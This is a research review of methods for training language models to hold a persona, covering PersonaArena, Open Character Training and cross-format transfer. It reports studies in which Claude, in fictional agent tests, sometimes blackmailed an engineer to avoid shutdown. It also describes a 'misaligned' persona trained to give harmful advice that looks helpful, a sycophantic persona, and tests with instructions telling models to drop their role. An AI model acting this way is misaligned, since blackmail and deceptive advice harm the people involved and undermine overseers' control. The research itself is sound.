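PersonaArena scores whole scenes but trains on single replies. The model under test plays a character from a set of 1,000 profiles based on blog posts. Other models play two or three supporting characters, and a model called the environment agent decides who reacts to whom and keeps track of the setting. A scene can stop once the main character has revealed enough about their background, personality, values, interests and experiences. Three judge models then score it on eight dimensions, and a fourth settles large disagreements.

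To make preference pairs, the researchers compared scenes in which different models had played the same person. They kept the 50 pairs of scenes with the largest gaps in overall score and split each into single steps. They used the step from the higher-scoring scene as the chosen reply and the step from the lower-scoring scene as the rejected one. This gave 665 ordinary DPO pairs, or about 13 from each pair of scenes.

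Each reply therefore gets its label from the scene around it. If Henry's scene won because of its ending, the reply with his fifth notebook would still be labeled as chosen. Choosing scenes with large gaps makes such errors less likely but doesn't remove them. The researchers describe the two replies as having the same prompt, which is easy to arrange for the first step. But the two scenes soon diverge, and a rejected reply may then look bad only because it belongs to a different story.

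The gain of about 5% over SFT came largely from richer interaction (up 15.7%) and greater adaptability (up 14.7%). But a better overall score for the scene evidently doesn't guarantee a steadier persona. After SFT, the model beat GPT-4.1 on immersion, which measures staying in character. After DPO, it beat GPT-4.1 on six of the eight dimensions but not on immersion, so its immersion score must have fallen.

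PersonaArena has better outside evidence than the other two studies, because the researchers also tested the model on two benchmarks from other groups:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | PersonaGym, overall | PersonaGym, persona consistency | RoleBench, share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.66 | 3.75 | 0.0% |
| SFT | 3.88 | 3.88 | 28.6% |
| SFT and DPO | 4.09 | 4.25 | 37.1% |

The profiles still came from PersonaArena, but the tasks and scoring didn't. Persona consistency on PersonaGym improved more after DPO than after SFT, which makes the lower immersion score less worrying. The RoleBench percentages are consistent with a test of 35 comparisons, in which case DPO's lead over SFT is only three wins. Neither result shows what happens late in a long conversation.

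### Credit, cost and the simulated partner

| | DynSess | Abdulhai and colleagues | PersonaArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge scores | A ten-turn segment | One line against the profile | A whole scene |
| How replies get credit | All replies in a segment share one label or reward | Each line has its own reward | Each reply inherits its scene's label |
| Main weakness | Can punish good replies | Can't see habits across turns | Can punish good replies and compare different situations |
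| New conversations during training | None for DSPO, many for GSRPO | Many | None |
| Partner in the test | The same simulator as in training | The same kind of partner model | Similar supporting characters, plus two outside benchmarks |

Judging more of the conversation makes it easier to see a bad habit but harder to tell which reply caused it. Averaging the scores of single replies doesn't solve this, because the average doesn't show which reply scored badly. *MUSE* (2026), which trains simulated users, scores each message and gives the whole conversation the average. If nine replies score 1 and one scores 0, the conversation gets 0.9. If the other conversations in its group average 0.8, training then encourages all ten replies, including the bad one.

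*MIMESIS* (2026), a method for training agents that work with users, keeps both kinds of information. It combines a reward for the whole conversation with notes on individual replies, and the notes are based on the simulated user's thoughts and reactions. For Mara, the reward could reflect that she had asked a question in every reply, and a note on the fifth question could record that the user had stopped answering. This application to role-play is untested.

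The compute each method needs depends mainly on how often the model has to produce new conversations. DynSess's search needs about 200,000 character replies (two models, 50 turns and 2,000 characters), but the trainer can reuse the resulting pairs. If GSRPO's sessions have ten turns, it needs about 160,000 new replies for each pass through the characters, and the researchers ran two passes. Each reply also needs a user message, and each session needs scoring. For each of Abdulhai and colleagues' three roles, PPO took about ten hours on at least three large GPUs, compared with five hours for KTO and half an hour for SFT. Generating and scoring the original conversations took another two to three days. Training on PersonaArena's 665 pairs takes little compute, but every scene behind them needed several models to act and judge.

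*OSPD* describes a method that may avoid some of this expense. The model writes its own replies and learns from a copy of itself that has extra information about the character, so it needs no reward model or separate teacher. *OSPD* reports that the method matches or beats multi-turn reinforcement learning on role-play benchmarks, and that the persona drifts much more slowly over conversations of up to 60 turns.

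Real users could replace the simulator. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how a commercial developer starts with conversations between models and then uses feedback from its users. The developer corrects this feedback for known biases and monitors the variety of the model's output for signs that the model is exploiting the reward. Real users are less predictable than a low-effort simulator, but they reward what they enjoy, which isn't always fidelity to the character.

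Someone training Mara could combine the parts of these methods that need fewer resources. The trainer would have the current model talk to several kinds of simulated user, find the first turn where Mara is inconsistent with her persona, and have the model continue from there several times. A judge would compare the next few turns of each continuation, and people would check a sample of its verdicts. For the final test, the trainer would use a simulator and a judge that were not used in training, and have the model write all of Mara's replies from turn 1 to turn 100.

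## Training a single persona into the model, and where it fails to carry over

Most of the methods described so far teach a model to follow whatever profile the prompt contains. A developer who needs only one persona can instead train it into the model, so that the model adopts it without a profile in the prompt.

Training a single persona into the model would suit a maritime museum that wants visitors to talk only to one character, Mara. The museum wouldn't have to send a long profile with every message, and visitors couldn't get rid of her by persuading the model to ignore its system prompt. But changing her history would mean training the model again. A website where users invent their own characters needs a model that follows profiles instead.

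*OSPD* gradually hides traits in the profile during training, so that the model has to store them in its weights. On CharacterBench, it scored 3.51 out of 5 for persona consistency, compared with 3.00 for SFT and 3.27 for a model trained on a much larger teacher model's replies.

### Eleven personas in three small models

Open Character Training, the method of Maiya and colleagues, starts with a *constitution*, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for a humorous persona includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter." Mara's might include "I tell people the truth even when a lie would comfort them."

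The researchers trained 11 personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (which puts the good of humanity first) and misaligned (which gives harmful advice that looks helpful). All of them are manners or values for an AI assistant, not fictional people. The sarcastic Llama's replies include a joke that it has no face because it is just a language model. The experiments therefore don't show whether training can also make a model play a character like Mara, who has a brother, spent years as a pilot and doesn't know about satellites.

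Training has five steps:

1. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. Some prompts come from a general dataset, and others are written to bring out particular traits. These answers are the chosen replies.
2. The student model answers the same prompts without the constitution. These are the rejected replies.
3. DPO trains the student on the pairs.
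4. The student then writes 12,000 texts in its new persona. Of these, 10,000 are reflections on itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 are ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself.
5. The student imitates these texts for one pass (SFT).

Unlike in Ji and colleagues' method, the context in the third step is only the conversation C, without a profile:

L = −log σ(β(Δ(y⁺ | C) − Δ(y⁻ | C)))

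With no description to consult, the model can reduce this loss only by showing the traits by default.

Maiya and colleagues trained three student models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, using batches of 32 and a learning rate printed as 5⁻⁵, presumably 5 × 10⁻⁵. They added an imitation term with a weight of 0.1 and a penalty on divergence from the reference model. They trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model, so a builder can store several personas without a full copy of the model for each.

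### Which traits the models choose

Because models' self-descriptions can mislead, Maiya and colleagues tested which traits the models chose to adopt. They gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered a real user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had adopted. The researchers used 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits to calculate an Elo score for each trait, as in chess ratings.

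Before training, the three models ranked the traits rather differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. After training in the loving persona, the correlation rose to 0.87. The models had evidently moved towards the same character, but they had all learned from the same teacher, GLM, which also served as the judge. Some of the agreement could therefore come from GLM's general manner. Training the three models on GLM's replies without a constitution would show how much of it does.

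The loving and flourishing personas also became less likely to choose traits such as arrogance. Maiya and colleagues take this suppression of opposing traits as a sign that models learn the spirit of a constitution. Elo scores are relative, so some traits have to fall when others rise. The fact that mostly opposites of the intended character fell is therefore better evidence than the drops themselves.

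### Attempts to talk the model out of its persona

In another test, the researchers added an instruction to 500 prompts, telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They used eight versions of this instruction. A classifier trained on the models' ordinary replies then had to identify which of the 11 personas had written each answer. If the models went back to sounding like a standard assistant, the classifier would do badly.

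Personas set by a system prompt often collapsed. Activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it generates text, held up well for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen. The trained personas were the most robust on average.

This robustness could be a problem for Mara, because a visitor who sincerely wants to know whether she is an AI might write something close to "Answer as your real self." The museum would still need exception pairs for such questions and would have to test them separately from ordinary attempts to break the character.

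### What the preference stage contributed

Maiya and colleagues ran some tests both after DPO and after the later SFT stage. In one, the original model answered the user's first message as usual, and the trained model then received that exchange and the request "Tell me more". The first two rows of the table show how well the classifier recognised the persona in the trained model's reply, as an F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The other rows show how often a judge model found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than those from each alternative.

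| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, DPO stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than DPO stage only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

Random guessing among 11 personas would give an F1 of about 0.09, so the DPO stage accounts for most of the recognisable persona. But a single ordinary reply in the conversation often made the DPO model drift back towards the assistant persona, and the later stage made this much less common. The test has only two turns, so it doesn't show whether either version would keep its persona over a long conversation.

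The comparison also doesn't show why each stage worked. No version was trained only to imitate the teacher's replies, so the value of the rejected replies is unknown. Nor was any version trained in the second stage on 12,000 ordinary chats in character, so the gain from that stage might come from the self-reflection, as Maiya and colleagues suspect, or just from more training on the persona.

They also report that general ability barely changed except in the misaligned persona. That is mostly right, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and 47.4% with the loving one. These drops are several times the standard error of about 1.2 points. Both versions also gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The misaligned Llama lost the most, falling from 67.4% to 53.9% on the knowledge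 test MMLU, but its constitution calls for misleading answers, so the lower score may reflect the persona working as intended.

### From chat to emails

All of these tests used chat, the format of the training pairs. A 2026 replication tested ten of the released personas in a different format, leaving out the misaligned one because access to it was restricted. Each model worked as an agent. It received a long system prompt listing its tools and a task from a user, then called tools and received simulated results until it sent an email. The replication ran the original classifier on the body of that email:

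| Version | F1 in chat | F1 in agents' emails |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | About chance |
| DPO stage only | – | 0.18–0.26 |
| Both stages | 0.86–0.94 | 0.29–0.55 |

The chat scores nearly match the 0.86 to 0.95 that Maiya and colleagues reported, but those figures are for second replies after "Tell me more", while the replication used first replies to ordinary prompts. The match therefore confirms that the classifier works on chat, but not that the original result replicates.

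The low email scores could mean that the persona had faded, or that a classifier trained on chat couldn't recognise it in an email. To help separate the two, a follow-up experiment removed the parts of the system prompt about acting as an agent and had the model draft the email instead of sending it. Most of the drop came from the agent setting, and a smaller part from the email format. If the classifier simply couldn't recognise the persona in emails, the drafts should have scored as badly as the sent ones.

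This suggests a real loss of persona but doesn't prove it. An agent's emails may be shorter or more formal than drafts written in chat, which would leave the classifier with fewer clues. A better test would be to show people two emails written for the same task, one by the trained model and one by the original, and ask which sounds more sarcastic or more loving. Some of the persona also remained, since the scores were above chance and rose with each stage of training.

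The persona's voice may not belong in these emails anyway. An email sent on a user's behalf should usually sound like the user, and few people want an assistant to be sarcastic to their clients. The persona's values should still apply, though. If the museum lets Mara answer letters from the public, she should be as honest in them as she is in conversation. A test of whether a persona carries over should therefore score voice and values separately. The classifier scores them together, and its results varied widely between personas.

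### New users, characters and dialogues

Besides the format, the user, the character and the dialogue can also change after training. Li, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied these three changes in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*. Their models follow profiles, so they can be given new characters. A model with Mara trained in always plays the same character, but it will still have new users and new kinds of conversation.

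The researchers fine-tuned 11 models on about 5,000 examples with English-language user descriptions, real-world characters and four-turn dialogues. They then tested the models on data that changed one element at a time, with users from German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean backgrounds, fictional characters, or dialogues that had eight turns or reworded questions. The further the test data was from the training data, the more performance fell.

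To measure the loss, Li and colleagues use mutual information, I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. They compare how strongly the model's replies depend on the context with how strongly the reference replies do:

R-EMI = I(X; Y_model) − I(X; Y_reference)

R-EMID = R-EMI on familiar data − R-EMI on new data

X consists of the user, the character, the dialogue and a short piece of reasoning that connects them. In an invented example, the model's replies on familiar data share 2.8 units of information with the context and the reference replies share 3.0, so R-EMI is 2.8 − 3.0 = −0.2. On new data the figures are 2.1 and 3.0, so R-EMI is −0.9. The loss from the change in data is −0.2 − (−0.9) = 0.7.

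Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on this loss:

R-EMID ≤ √(2/3) · H · (√D_user + √D_character + √D_dialogue) + 8Δ^¼

Each D is the distance between the training and test data for one element. H is the greatest uncertainty about a reply, and Δ bounds how far the model's replies are from the reference ones. Because of the square roots, a change four times as large only doubles its term. The last term is large even for an accurate model. If Δ is 0.0001, the term is 8 × 0.1 = 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the limit is not very tight, so it is more useful for comparing risks than for predicting an actual loss.

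Risk was highest with new users, especially Chinese ones. According to the paper, a user's background also affects which characters and topics they choose. But these tests changed the language as well as the user, so they don't show that a new English-speaking user would pose as much risk. The dialogue test stopped at eight turns, so we can't tell whether the lower risk it found in longer dialogues would hold at turn 50.

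Reinforcement learning was the only training method compared that improved on SFT fairly consistently. Adding about 3,000 generated dialogues gave mixed results, and training on a stronger model's written reasoning made performance worse. The study didn't test preference pairs. Ji and colleagues came closer to doing so when they tested PCL on 17 unseen characters, but their baseline is doubtful.

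### Training in more than one setting

Larger models have this problem too. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a developer's summary of its own experience rather than a controlled experiment, but Anthropic has far more data and computing power than the researchers behind the open models.

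*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving values. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools. In fictional tests where the model acted as an agent, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The character also seemed partly tied to the name Claude, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was called something else.

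Training on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in scenarios much like the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding explanations of the model's values to the examples reduced it further, to about 3%. In the best dataset, which was less like the tests, Claude advised users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked about as well on the tests as some 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment.

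Chat data can therefore affect how an agent behaves, as long as it teaches the reasons for an action. Kutasov and colleagues also got a substantial improvement by adding tool descriptions to chat training, even though the tools were not useful for the user's request. Anthropic has proposed a related method, model spec midtraining, which trains a model on a description of its intended behaviour before training it on demonstrations.

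A trait can also survive a change of format without chat-style preference pairs. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models to be moderately cautious with money. The model should take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100, but not a sure $5 over a 75% chance of $600. The student wrote its own answers, and a frozen copy of the same model with the constitution K in its prompt served as the teacher. Training reduced the average of

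log π(y | C) − log π₀(y | K, C)

over the student's answers y. This is the KL divergence between the student without the constitution and the teacher with it, so the loss reaches zero when the two behave identically.

Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format of the decisions, for example by requiring a tool call or replacing numbers with words such as "likely". On two Qwen models, the best students made the right choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original multiple-choice questions with SFT or DPO. When the fixed options were removed, the models trained on those questions often still followed their training template and staked the whole budget on the gamble.

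However, on two Gemma models, SFT and DPO did as well as the new method or better. The Qwen figures are also for the best of 12 constitutions, which favours the new method. The new method's training data was broader, with 960 open-ended situations in 16 fields, including some about agents, while the DPO model was trained on 600 pairs in a single format. The result may therefore be due more to varied data than to the choice between DPO and distillation.

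On all four models, writing the constitution as statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than writing it as procedures for particular situations. As a side effect, the training made all four more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. A trait can therefore affect behaviour that the constitution doesn't mention and still fail to appear in an email.

For the museum, these results suggest writing Mara's constitution as statements about who she is, and training her on letters, emails and tool-use tasks as well as chat. Some chosen replies should give her reasons, such as why she won't tell the trawlerman's wife a comforting lie. Nobody has yet tested whether these steps would make a fictional character carry over better, so the museum should keep at least one format out of training and use it for the final test.
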